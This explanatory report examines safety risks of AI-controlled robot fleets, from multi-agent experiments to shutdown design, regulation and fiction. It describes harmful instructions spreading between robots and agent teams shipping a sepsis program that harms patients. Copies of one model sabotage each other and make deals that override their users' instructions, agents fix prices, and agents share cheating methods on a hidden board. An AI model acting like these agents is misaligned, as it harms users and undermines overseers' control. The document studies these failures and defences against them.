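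The experiments used three scenarios: a warehouse patrol in which each robot had to stay in its zone, a hospital with rules about patients' privacy, and an escort for hazardous cargo. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2 ran the robots in all three. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 ran them only in the warehouse.

Huang and colleagues counted 832 unsafe events. The robot the attacker spoke to triggered 320 directly, and messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512, or 61.5%. In 86 cases the instruction had passed through at least five steps. The attack needed between 3 and 12 rounds on average, depending on the model and scenario. The paper does not give the number of trials, so readers cannot calculate the rate of unsafe events.

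A model that resists harmful requests from a person may still accept them from another robot. GPT-5.1 got a perfect score on a separate test of whether a single robot resists such requests, but it scored 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1 for spread within the team. That score gives extra weight to long chains of messages, so it isn't the share of robots that misbehaved. It also doesn't measure how many other robots each compromised robot persuades, which determines whether an instruction dies out or spreads through a large fleet.

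The experiment's only safeguard was the written rules each robot started with. A separate program that kept every robot inside its zone would have prevented the patrol's violations, whatever the messages contained. In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 attacks on robots like these and 61 defences, and found that trust between robots had been comparatively neglected. They recommend designing teams on the assumption that some members may be faulty or hostile.

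AI agents don't always follow one another. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) used language models to repeat a classic experiment on herding, which means ignoring one's own information to follow the crowd. Traders take turns buying or selling an asset, and each has a private hint about its value and can see what earlier traders did. The models followed their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for people. Cascades, in which traders disregard their own information, were also rarer, at 0 to 9% compared with about 20% for people.

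The traders only watched what others did, whereas Huang and colleagues' robots received messages telling them what to do. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so a model could plausibly ignore what other agents do and still follow their instructions. Hansen and Lee also induced herding in some versions of their experiment. Agents that rely on their own information will still act alike if they all have the same information, as Ezaki and colleagues' drivers did.

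Newer models seem better at spotting a liar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. When that rate was higher, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while the newer Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

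An agent must also be able to persuade the others when it is right. Anthropic tested this by giving groups of four agents a choice. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17 to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If only one robot in a delivery team knew that a bridge was closed, the others might well outvote it if they were running one of the weaker models.

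### Teams that check less

Agents can also influence one another just by sharing the work. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* reports that on 12 consulting and software tasks, teams of AI agents served business goals better than a single agent, but were less aligned.

In one experiment in *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents, all running the same Claude model, built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They couldn't do both, so they had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first target meant treating at least 27 of them.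 At $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one discharged, that would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient.

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each version about 30 times with each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's program did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so the gap did not simply grow with ability.

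The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, or to try to fix it if they noticed. Each programmer sensibly kept to its assigned part, but as a result nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Social psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility.

On the sepsis task, differences in testing, noticing and fixing statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker on the news task. An AI labelled these behaviours from transcripts after learning how each run had ended, which may have exaggerated the link.

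Srinivasan and colleagues tried having agents review one another's work, adding a group chat, and telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, but none of these remedies worked reliably. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work, and make one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished system, with permission to change anyone's code. This brought the teams close to the single agent's level on both tasks, though one model was still 8 points short on the news task. All five models were Claude models, so other companies' models may respond differently.

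### One agent for each user

The agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments had a common task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) instead studied agents that worked for different users and had to share a resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with one agent that served all the users, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

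Teams of agents did worse than a single agent in every setting. When researchers' agents shared a computing budget, teams running Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible result, while a single agent achieved 64%. Agents in larger teams were less likely to act at all. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of the agents acted in teams of four, but only 10% did in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

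Sometimes the agents communicated but acted too soon. In group food orders and bookings, an agent usually received the message containing another user's request, but in a third to a half of cases it had not read the message when it placed the order. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with and without a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73% of reruns with the rule and 45% without it.

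Better instructions helped even more in the clinic task, where urgent patients needed appointments on a full calendar. They raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the computing budget task, adding a team leader helped at every team size. People could fix these teams' failures, at least in an experiment where somebody was in charge.

Often nobody is in charge of all the AI agents in a city. Robots from six delivery companies may need the same charging points, and no company can appoint a leader for the others. A company can put one agent in charge of its own fleet, and that agent can catch faults that agents responsible for single parts would miss. But this conflicts with segmentation, because an intruder who captures that agent gains authority over the whole system. The company could limit this risk by letting its safety agent halt a software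 release but not write one.

### The argument that copies share goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that future agents might deliberately cooperate against people. If two AIs can each achieve their goals more easily by working together at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to. Bengio and colleagues single out copies and improved versions of the same system, because these are likely to share the same goals. They add that very capable AIs may find cooperation easier than people do, because they can communicate quickly and might be able to inspect one another's workings.

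Copies of an AI model have a reason to help each other if their goals require the same outcome, such as putting the city's robots under AI control. Goals with the same wording can still conflict. If two copies each have the goal "my user's parcel to arrive first", only one can succeed. Today's agents mostly take their goals from their instructions, so copies of one model can easily end up opposed. They can also disagree because they have different information. For example, a copy that has seen evidence of a trap may refuse a plan that another copy considers safe.

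This objection is strongest for copies that work for different people. But if training had given the model a lasting aim of its own, every copy would share that aim, whatever its instructions were. An AI that had taken control of the delivery company's server could also start 1,000 copies of itself and write all their instructions, and it would have no reason to make those instructions conflict.

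Those copies would still have to work well together. Paliskara and colleagues point out that a large number of agents worked together to produce OpenAI's 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. Large groups of agents can therefore cooperate on a common goal when people organise them.

### Three copies with conflicting instructions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct test of the objection. It gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared computer and told each to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours, and Anthropic did 120 runs with each model it tested.

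The copies of the model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began stopping one another's programs, locking one another's accounts and disguising their own software as another copy's work. This is good evidence that running the same model does not by itself make agents cooperate.

Many of the fights ended in a truce, including 98% of runs with Mythos 5. In some of these, one copy locked out the others and then let them back in. Runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the copies apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a person to step in, which is what their users would probably have wanted.

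In several runs, however, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves with a speed contest between the programming languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The copy working in Rust proposed measures that looked neutral but were likely to favour it. The contest did little harm, but it shows that agents with opposing instructions can make a deal that overrides those instructions without asking anyone.

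Another of Anthropic's experiments comes closer to cooperation against people's interests. Between three and eight agents sold the same goods, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by reading the public listings. These agents did not share a goal, so Bengio and colleagues' more general argument may matter more than their argument about copies. In a repeated game that rewarded cooperation, however, agents that could talk to one another all betrayed their partners at the same moment.

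Agents have also cooperated without permission outside experiments designed to study cooperation. The most notable case is the OpenAI agents that used a hidden message board to swap ways to cheat. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, notes that some of them justified continuing the attack by saying that others were doing it, and that there is no public evidence that any tried to report or stop it. But he thinks an agent would probably have found the board only if it was already looking for a way to cheat, and the group never pursued anything beyond the answers to its tests.

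Anderson warns that a model may behave well in almost every situation but badly in a particular one. If many copies meet that situation together, they may all start behaving badly at once, even though none has a lasting aim or a plan made with the others. For an operator, this could be as sudden as a conspiracy, but the operator would not detect it in advance by searching for secret agreements.

### From software agents to machines

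Nearly all these experiments used software agents, and Huang and colleagues' robots were simulated. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2025 that groups of advanced AI agents were still rare and that the existing ones often worked under tight control, as in automated warehouses. A warehouse robot that accepts only a destination and a speed cannot process a persuasive message or negotiate a truce.

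Shared mistakes carry over to robots most directly, because two robots with the same model and similar camera images are likely to make similar choices. But a jam like the one in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment is unlikely within a single well-run fleet, because the control server can count how many cars it has sent down each road. A jam is more likely when cars from several companies, or household agents booking rides, receive the same traffic warning and can't see one another's plans.

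Robots that take requests from one another in ordinary language can also influence each other, and makers may build more of them because they are easier to combine into teams. Physical limits and separate brakes would still restrain a robot that had been misled. However, the agents in Anthropic's experiment could apologise and restore a deleted program, while two robots fighting over a doorway might injure someone before they settled the conflict.

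The evidence on deliberate cooperation is the hardest to apply because no experiment here gave agents both a lasting aim against people and a fleet to pursue it with. Disagreement among AI agents also protects people only if several agents must agree before the machines move, and most fleets don't require this.

The results on teams may apply soonest to software agents that help run a fleet of robots. A company could have AI agents write its updates, check its maps and answer its robots' queries, much as the agents in Srinivasan and colleagues' study built a hospital program. If eight agents each wrote part of a new braking program and none tested the whole program, all 1,000 robots could install it overnight.

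## Whether people could stop a fleet

In the spring of 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, began running a crisis exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which players had to advise the President during an attack through hijacked machines. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs over two months. The players acted as senior members of the National Security Council, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third group had one official and eleven analysts, while the fourth consisted entirely of officials.

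The game begins after a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power utilities. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks are under way around the world. Nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in the game, investigators trace the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

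The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If an AI was acting on its own, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, the players also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and preparing plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

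Every group wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. The players didn't know which machines were most vulnerable, or how to halt them without cutting off something people needed. They would also have to work through the machines' manufacturers and operators, some of them abroad. Some players wanted a physical shutdown switch in each machine, in case an attacker had compromised the software. Two groups discussed what ordinary people should do. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that civilians would wreck equipment the country would need for its recovery.

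An exercise like this is good at showing what decision-makers don't know. Four groups asked which machines they could switch off and how, which is reasonable evidence that officials would not have the answer ready in a real crisis. But the exercise is no evidence of how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the script. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to a rogue AI agent, but they were reacting to a scenario in which the agents had already spread around the world. The exercise also didn't test a real shutdown, though an engineer from a robotaxi company could have told the players a good deal about what its halt command does.

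### Stops and limits built into the machine

The simplest safeguard is a button on the machine that cuts power to the motors. It has to be wired directly to the power supply, because an intruder who controls the robot's computer can make it ignore a button that only sends the computer a signal. Feng and colleagues call the layer of sensors, motors and power supply the last line of defence against physical harm. But someone has to reach the button, and technicians would need many hours to get to all 1,000 of the delivery company's robots. Passers-by could reach them much faster, but a button that anyone can press also helps thieves steal the groceries. Two-legged humanoids are also likely to fall over if they lose power.

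Limits on speed and force work even if nobody notices the attack. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the delivery robot's top speed would cut its energy by three-quarters. It would also double the time the robots spend travelling, and the company might need almost twice as many of them. Feng and colleagues cite ISO/TS 15066, a technical document for robots that work beside people, which tabulates limits for the force, pressure and energy a human body can bear. The limits have to be set somewhere an over-the-air update can't change them, such as in the gearing or a separate motor controller. Even with these limits, 1,000 robots could still block a street.

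Vermeer and colleagues include such limits in a list of nine example policies. Two others would keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) out of the programs that control mobile robots, and prevent it from building or downloading those programs without a person's approval and supervision. A narrower AI would navigate and do the work. Robots would then be less resourceful if hijacked, but also less useful in normal times, and regulators would have to decide which general-purpose robot models count as AGI. These two policies would not stop a robot from obeying an AI that had taken over the control server.

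### Safer updates

If a company signs its updates, the signing key becomes one of the most valuable things it has to guard. The company can require two engineers to approve each release, which also hinders a dishonest insider, but an urgent fix then has to wait for both approvals.

Staged updates take time, and rare faults can take surprisingly long to find. Suppose a new version has a fault that appears on average once in 1,000 robot-days of work. A full fleet of 1,000 robots would have the fault about once a day. Ten robots testing the new version for a week would do 70 robot-days of work and have only a 7% chance of revealing it. A hundred robots would need about a month to have a 95% chance. If only snow triggers the fault, a trial in June will miss it no matter how many robots take part.

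Urgent fixes can't wait a month, but the CrowdStrike outage is a good reason to send even those in stages over several hours.

Vermeer and colleagues argue that their rule of updating robots only by cable, at authorised charging stations, would keep hijackers out and ensure regular updates. But a robot that charges once a day would wait about twelve hours on average for an urgent fix, and a hijacked robot may not come back to charge at all. The cable also isolates the robots less than it appears to, because the charging stations probably fetch the software from the company's server, where an intruder with the signing key could replace it. The rule would not have helped with DJI's vacuum cleaners, whose worst flaw was in the company's servers.

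### Dividing the fleet

Segmentation limits how far a stolen password reaches, but a divided fleet can't pool its spare robots. Suppose customers need 900 of the 1,000 robots on average, and demand varies randomly from moment to moment. A single fleet would almost never run short. If the company splits it into ten districts of 100 robots, each needing 90 on average, any one district would run short about 14% of the time, and at least one would be short about three-quarters of the time.

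The company could lend robots between districts, but a borrowed robot would have to accept commands from another district's server, which would reopen the route that segmentation closed. It could buy more robots instead. With 110 robots, a district would run short only about 2% of the time, so in this example the protection requires roughly 100 extra robots in total.

Using different AI models in different parts of the fleet is even more expensive. The company has to test each model separately, and if only half the fleet runs the same model, robots that pool their experience have fewer attempts to learn from. The models may also share blind spots, as the evidence from language models suggests. But the company can halt the robots that run a misbehaving model and keep the others working. In an emergency, a manager will probably order a stop sooner if it loses half the day's business rather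 than all of it.

### A separate channel for the stop command

An intruder who controls the server can block any halt command that goes through it. An independent shutdown channel avoids this by giving each robot a second receiver, with its own radio link and keys, that can stop the robot safely whatever the main computer does. The company has to pay for 1,000 extra receivers and a second network it may never use, and it has to test them regularly, since a fault in an unused system can go unnoticed for years.

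Vermeer and colleagues want mobile robots to have shutdown receivers, but such protections quickly add openings for attackers. They suggest banning wireless reception except from authorised sources, but they would also require receivers for human controllers, for signals that keep robots away from dangerous places, and for shutdown commands. Anyone who could forge the keep-away signal could herd robots or pen them in. The researchers also want each robot to broadcast its position and condition, which would help bystanders and the police tell which robots are behaving normally but also help attackers find the robots.

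The larger problem is that an attacker could also use a channel that can stop every machine. A shutdown would be an expensive nuisance for a grocery company, but it could kill people in a city where robots carried medicines and drove the ambulances. Designers can reduce the danger by letting the channel carry only the stop command, so that whoever captures it can't steer the robots. They can also give each district separate keys, though staff would then have to send ten commands to stop the whole fleet.

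Another precaution is to require approval from more than one person. The table is based on an assumed 1% chance each year that thieves steal any given manager's key, and an assumed 5% chance that any given manager is out of reach in an emergency.

| Who must approve a stop | Yearly chance that thieves could halt the fleet | Chance that managers could not halt it when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 1% | 5% |
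| Both of two managers | 0.01% | 9.8% |
| Any two of three managers | 0.03% | 0.7% |

Requiring any two of three managers protects against both stolen keys and absent managers better than relying on one, as long as the thefts and absences are independent. They would not be independent if all three managers kept their keys on the same network, or if the attack also disabled the telephones. One of RAND's groups expected a rogue AI agent to have compromised much of the world's telecommunications and wanted a trusted backup.

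Engineers can also design each robot to work only while it keeps receiving signed messages to continue. An intruder then can't prevent a stop by cutting the link. But anyone with a radio jammer can halt the robots nearby, and a network failure can halt all of them.

### When stopping is dangerous

A robot that halts on a quiet pavement is usually safe, but the robotaxis that stopped on Wuhan's ring roads left passengers sitting in fast traffic. A driver at 70 miles an hour needs roughly 100 metres to stop, so a car that halts just beyond a bend can cause a crash even if its software works perfectly from then on.

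Moving to the side of the road reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A driverless lorry that breaks down can't set up warning triangles as a driver would. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that American regulators have granted an exemption that lets driverless lorries use warning beacons on the cab when they stop on a highway shoulder. Todd Spencer, who heads an association of independent truckers, objected to relaxing safety standards for the industry. His members have a commercial interest in the matter, but a road test could settle whether approaching drivers notice a beacon on the cab as early as they notice triangles farther back.

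A drone in flight has to come down somewhere. Vermeer and colleagues propose an order of priorities for a malfunctioning drone: avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, then go to a safe area and wait for repair. If it can't land safely, it should crash where it will not kill anyone or destroy anything vital. Stopping a whole fleet is harder. If a company ordered 100 drones to land on ten pads, and each landing took a minute, the last ten would have to circle for nine minutes. If the drones had only five minutes of reserve power, half would run out before landing. The company would need extra landing sites or a way to bring the drones down in groups.

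The safest way to stop a car is to have it pull over, but this requires working cameras and software that can interpret traffic. Those parts may have failed or be under an intruder's control. Cutting the power doesn't depend on them, but it leaves the car in its lane. A second, simpler computer that can only pull the car over would be a good compromise. It would need its own access to the brakes, the steering and at least some sensors, which adds cost and another program that could go wrong.

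### Can people use the switch in time?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a working off switch may not be enough. They accept that switching an AI system off is practical and effective in many settings, particularly when it runs on known computers. But people have to notice the danger in time, find the parts responsible and stop them without creating a greater hazard. Even then, they may stop one system while others continue to act on its output. For example, the delivery company could switch off an AI that had been writing its software and still have faulty brakes in 1,000 robots.

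Delay matters more for faster machines. If staff take ten minutes to notice a problem and agree on a response, a robot moving at four miles an hour can travel about two-thirds of a mile, and a car at 30 miles an hour can travel five. Noticing a problem can take far longer, as it did with the hidden message board that OpenAI's agents used. Automatic limits can help by slowing or stopping a machine at a warning sign, before anyone understands the cause.

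People who depend on a fleet may hesitate to halt it even after they notice signs of an attack. If halting the fleet costs H and letting an attack continue would cost D, a manager who wants to minimize expected loss should halt the fleet when the probability of an attack exceeds H / D. If an attack would cost $10 million and a halt costs $100,000 in late groceries, that threshold is 1%. If the robots also supply hospitals and a halt costs $5 million, the threshold rises to 50%. The second manager is therefore much more likely to halt the fleet too late, even if the switch works equally well in both cases.

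Sienicki and Sienicki therefore emphasise independent backups and staff who still know how to work without the system. In the example, a contract with human couriers might bring the cost of a halt back to $500,000, and the manager could then act on a 5% suspicion. The couriers would have to practise occasionally, and the company would have to pay them even in years when nothing went wrong.

The reply to the off-switch argument is that operators already stop their fleets when they need to. Waymo and Baidu both suspended service after their cars stalled. When California barred Waymo from its freeways in November 2026, the company also restricted freeway driving elsewhere to evaluate the cars' performance (Paoletto 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Nobody depended on those trips so heavily that the companies couldn't stop them.

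This reply is convincing for most faults and ordinary carelessness, but much less so for a fleet captured by an attacker, because in all these cases the company still controlled its servers and wanted the cars to stop. California's ban took effect six days after three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, which would be far too slow against an attacker. RAND's players were also asking about a harder problem, how to shut down systems across many companies at once, and one company's ability to park its own cars would help little with that.

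The reply may also weaken as people come to rely on the machines. Land Line reports that the company Aurora expects to have 30,000 driverless lorries on American highways by 2030. Such company forecasts are often optimistic, but if that many lorries carried food and fuel, halting them all would be a far more serious decision than pausing a taxi service for a night.

### What the law requires in December 2026

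Some of these safeguards are becoming legal duties, though the rules depend on the type of machine and on where it operates.

| Rules | Machines covered | In force in December 2026 | Still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's rules for autonomous vehicles | Driverless cars on the state's public roads | Emergency contact, remote immobilisation, orders to clear an area, immediate restrictions | Some provisions take effect in phases |
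| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Most connected products; cars have separate rules | Reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Main product security duties, December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Many robots used at work; not road vehicles, aircraft or military machines | A few provisions, mainly on the bodies that assess machines | Main duties, 20 January 2027 |

California's rules come closest to requiring that a fleet can be stopped. The state adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets* links them to a series of problems in San Francisco, including the Waymo cars that blocked junctions during the blackout.

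Since 1 July, California DMV's *Order to Adopt* has required a company to certify that its staff will answer emergency officials within 30 seconds and can immobilise a car remotely, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. When officials send an electronic message to clear an area, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The cars may take longer to get out, because the limit applies only to the company's instruction. Enough forged messages could keep the fleet off much of a city's streets, though they could not steer a car into anyone.

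The company must also monitor its link to each driverless car continuously, using a redundant network, and explain what the car does if the link fails. It must describe how a car with a dangerous fault will come to a controlled stop, away from moving traffic where practicable. It must certify that its cars meet current industry standards for resisting cyberattacks and false control commands. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", it can immediately restrict the number of cars, the roads they use or their hours. The company can request a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

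Much of this relies on what companies say about themselves, though they sign their plans and reports under penalty of perjury, and the department can consult outside experts about a company's safety case. One provision bars a maker from letting privately owned cars drive themselves on public roads until they have installed the available safety, legal and map updates that the maker has validated and released. This fixes known flaws, but it may also reduce variety by pushing the cars towards the same version of the software. The maker can still release an update in stages if it treats the update as available only to the cars whose turn has come.

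The EU's Cyber Resilience Act could help with the attribution problem that divided RAND's players. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw in their products that attackers are exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. The national response team that receives the report normally passes it to the other countries where the product is sold. If one flawed component affected robots from several makers, officials could see the pattern sooner than any one maker could.

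The reporting duty covers products already sold, including those the maker no longer supports, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. But makers don't have to search their old products for flaws, and a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has used doesn't count as one that attackers are exploiting. DJI found no evidence of misuse, so it might have had nothing to report if the duty had applied in February. The wider technical requirements start in December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. Products sold before then are generally exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, Addleshaw Goddard adds. A household could therefore keep an insecure robot for years.

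The EU's new machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will not generally apply until 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency. Until then, new machines must meet a 2006 directive, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, aircraft, military and police machines, and many household appliances, so it will matter much more for warehouse robots than for robotaxis, delivery drones or robot vacuum cleaners.

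The new requirements include protection against tampering and a supervisory function for autonomous mobile machines, according to the trade magazine Mondo Macchina. CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, says the machine must send information and alerts to its supervisor, who can stop and restart it. Makers will have to guard the supervisor's account as carefully as a shutdown channel, because an intruder who took it over might be able to restart a machine that staff had stopped.

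## How fiction shapes what the public expects

More people have watched a film in which robots turn on their owners than have read a regulation on how to stop a mobile robot. *I, Robot* alone took about $353 million at the box office in 2004. The public therefore already has a picture of a robot fleet when someone explains the risks of one. Five well-known works differ quite a lot in the picture they give, especially in how their machines receive orders. They don't all tell the story of a single hostile mind that sends its machines to war until a hero finds the off switch.

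### From leaflets to network links

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a 1920 Czech play. Its Robots are artificial living workers that one company makes on an island and sells worldwide. They have no radio link or central brain, so their revolt spreads through printed leaflets. In the 1923 English version, a mail boat brings bales of these to the island, with orders for Robots everywhere to kill all people, spare the factories and railways, and then go back to work.

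The company's managers argue about the cause while the Robots surround the house. One of them confesses that he secretly made a few hundred Robots more irritable. Another replies that only one Robot in a million was changed, and blames the number of Robots the company has sold. Karnofsky's argument is similar, since it also depends more on numbers than on exceptional minds.

In Čapek's play, the managers had also planned something like segmentation. Each country would get its own factory, making Robots of a different colour and language, so that no single leaflet could reach them all. The managers also meant to make the groups hate one another. The Robots revolt before this can happen and win, but they can't make more Robots because one of the people has burned the only instructions. Eight million Robots die in a year, and the rest expect to be extinct within twenty years. Čapek wrote the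 play more than a century before Lee and Cotra debated whether AI could do without people.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a supercomputer control of its nuclear weapons and seals it inside a mountain with its own reactor so that no enemy can disable it. Colossus discovers that the Soviet Union has a similar computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, each computer launches a missile. The governments restore the link, and the computers merge. Colossus has programmers executed for trying to overload it, and a secret plan to fit the missiles with fake triggers also fails. The film ends with Colossus ruling the world, because the protections against enemies also stop its owners from disabling it.

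In *The Terminator* (1984), the American military hands its defences to Skynet, a computer system that one character describes as "hooked into everything". Skynet decides that all humans are a threat and starts a nuclear war. But most of the film follows one robot that Skynet has sent back to 1984, before Skynet exists to give it orders. As a result, one of the most famous images of networked AI is a machine that works alone. In the third film, from 2003, Skynet is software spread over thousands of servers, and the heroes who set out to destroy its core find that it doesn't have one.

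The film *I, Robot* comes closest to depicting a real fleet. In Chicago in 2035, a company's newest household robots keep a permanent link to its central computer, VIKI. She concludes that people will destroy themselves unless restrained, and uses the link to make the robots ignore their rule against harming humans. They impose a curfew and destroy the older models. One specially built robot has no link to the company and helps the hero. When the hero destroys VIKI, the other robots immediately go back to normal, because the company had in effect put its whole fleet on one control server with no segmentation.

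In the 2003 miniseries *Battlestar Galactica*, the humans' machines fail together when the Cylons, robots that people once built, attack after forty years of truce. A Cylon agent who looks human has seduced a defence scientist, obtained access codes through him and planted malicious software in the military network, which leaves most of the fleet helpless. The Galactica, an old warship about to become a museum, escapes the sabotage because its computers were never networked. The sabotage plot is a reasonable account of an insider attack on shared software, and of the value of having one ship that doesn't run it.

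### Enemies and breakdowns

The table compares the five stories with three documented cases.

| Case | One mind in command | Wish to rule or kill people | Open combat | One point that ends the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R.U.R.* | No, though leaders emerge | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Colossus* | Yes, after two computers merge | To rule | Missile strikes | Yes, but nobody can reach it |
| *The Terminator* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Skynet's defence grid |
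| *I, Robot* | Yes | To rule | Yes | VIKI |
| *Battlestar Galactica* | None appears | Yes | Yes | No |
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | No | No | No | Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but repaired nothing |
| Wuhan stoppage, 2026 | No sign of one | No sign of it | No | Unknown |
| Yarbo lawnmowers, 2026 | A researcher with a joystick | No | No | Yarbo could close its remote access |

Only *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* fit the standard picture in every column. All five stories have an enemy, and none of the three real cases did. Hackers have hijacked household robots, so real enemies do exist. But someone who knew only the stories would not expect a fleet to fail because a program looked for a 21st value in a list of 20.

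The stories also differ from real incidents in what happens when the machines stop. In *I, Robot*, destroying the central computer makes every robot harmless at once, whereas the cars in Wuhan were dangerous because they had stopped. Someone who learned from films that shutting down the centre makes people safe would be wrong about robotaxis and drones.

Storytellers have practical reasons to prefer enemies to server faults. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) points out that film and television need bodies on screen, that conflict holds an audience's attention, and that studios fund films resembling those that have already made money. E. M. Forster's 1909 short story "The Machine Stops" is an exception, about people who depend on one vast machine for everything until it breaks down. It is the closest classic fiction comes to depicting a common-cause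 failure, but far fewer people know it than know the Terminator.

In *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema*, Valdivia Alonso (2026) examined nine feature films, each with at least 200,000 votes on the film website IMDb, and linked the dystopian live-action ones to pessimistic ideas about technology. A study of this kind can show what audiences watch, but finding out what they come to believe requires other methods.

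### Correlation and effect

Early research mostly established that the imagery was common. The Royal Society based its report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 with more than 150 academics, journalists, politicians and others. One analysis presented there covered the subtitles of over 100,000 films and found that gaining or losing control was a recurring theme in those about AI. The report states that stories influence how people see AI, but this was the participants' judgement, and nobody measured an effect.

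A year later, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reported a survey of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom. Of the 622 who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots. Respondents then read short statements of eight common hopes and fears, one of which the researchers called "Uprising". About 44% had heard of it, 45% were concerned about it and 7% were excited by it. Thirty percent thought it likely and 16% thought it unlikely.

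The statement behind those numbers was "AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us", which doesn't mention robots or violence, so agreeing with it doesn't imply belief in a robot revolt. A person worried about banking software could have agreed with it. A different fear, that people would come to rely too much on machines and lose their jobs and relationships to them, was better known (55%) and more worrying (51%). The concern about overreliance is much closer to the real problem of a city that can't function when its robots stop.

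The survey also reveals little about where the fears came from. Cave and colleagues asked whether people had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", which doesn't separate films from news or friends. Only 14 respondents mentioned fiction, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*, while two named *The Terminator*. The researchers considered this too few to support any conclusion. The low number doesn't show that fiction had no influence, since people often forget where they got an idea. About 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops, but this feeling was unrelated to which of the eight ideas they knew. If frightening stories made people feel helpless, one might expect a link.

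People report a much stronger influence when asked directly. In a survey of students at an Indian university, Negir (2026) found that 67.5% said science fiction films were a primary influence on their views of AI. The students were also hopeful about AI in healthcare, so the films had evidently not left them only with fear. But people are poor judges of what has influenced them, and asking about films makes them more likely to name films.

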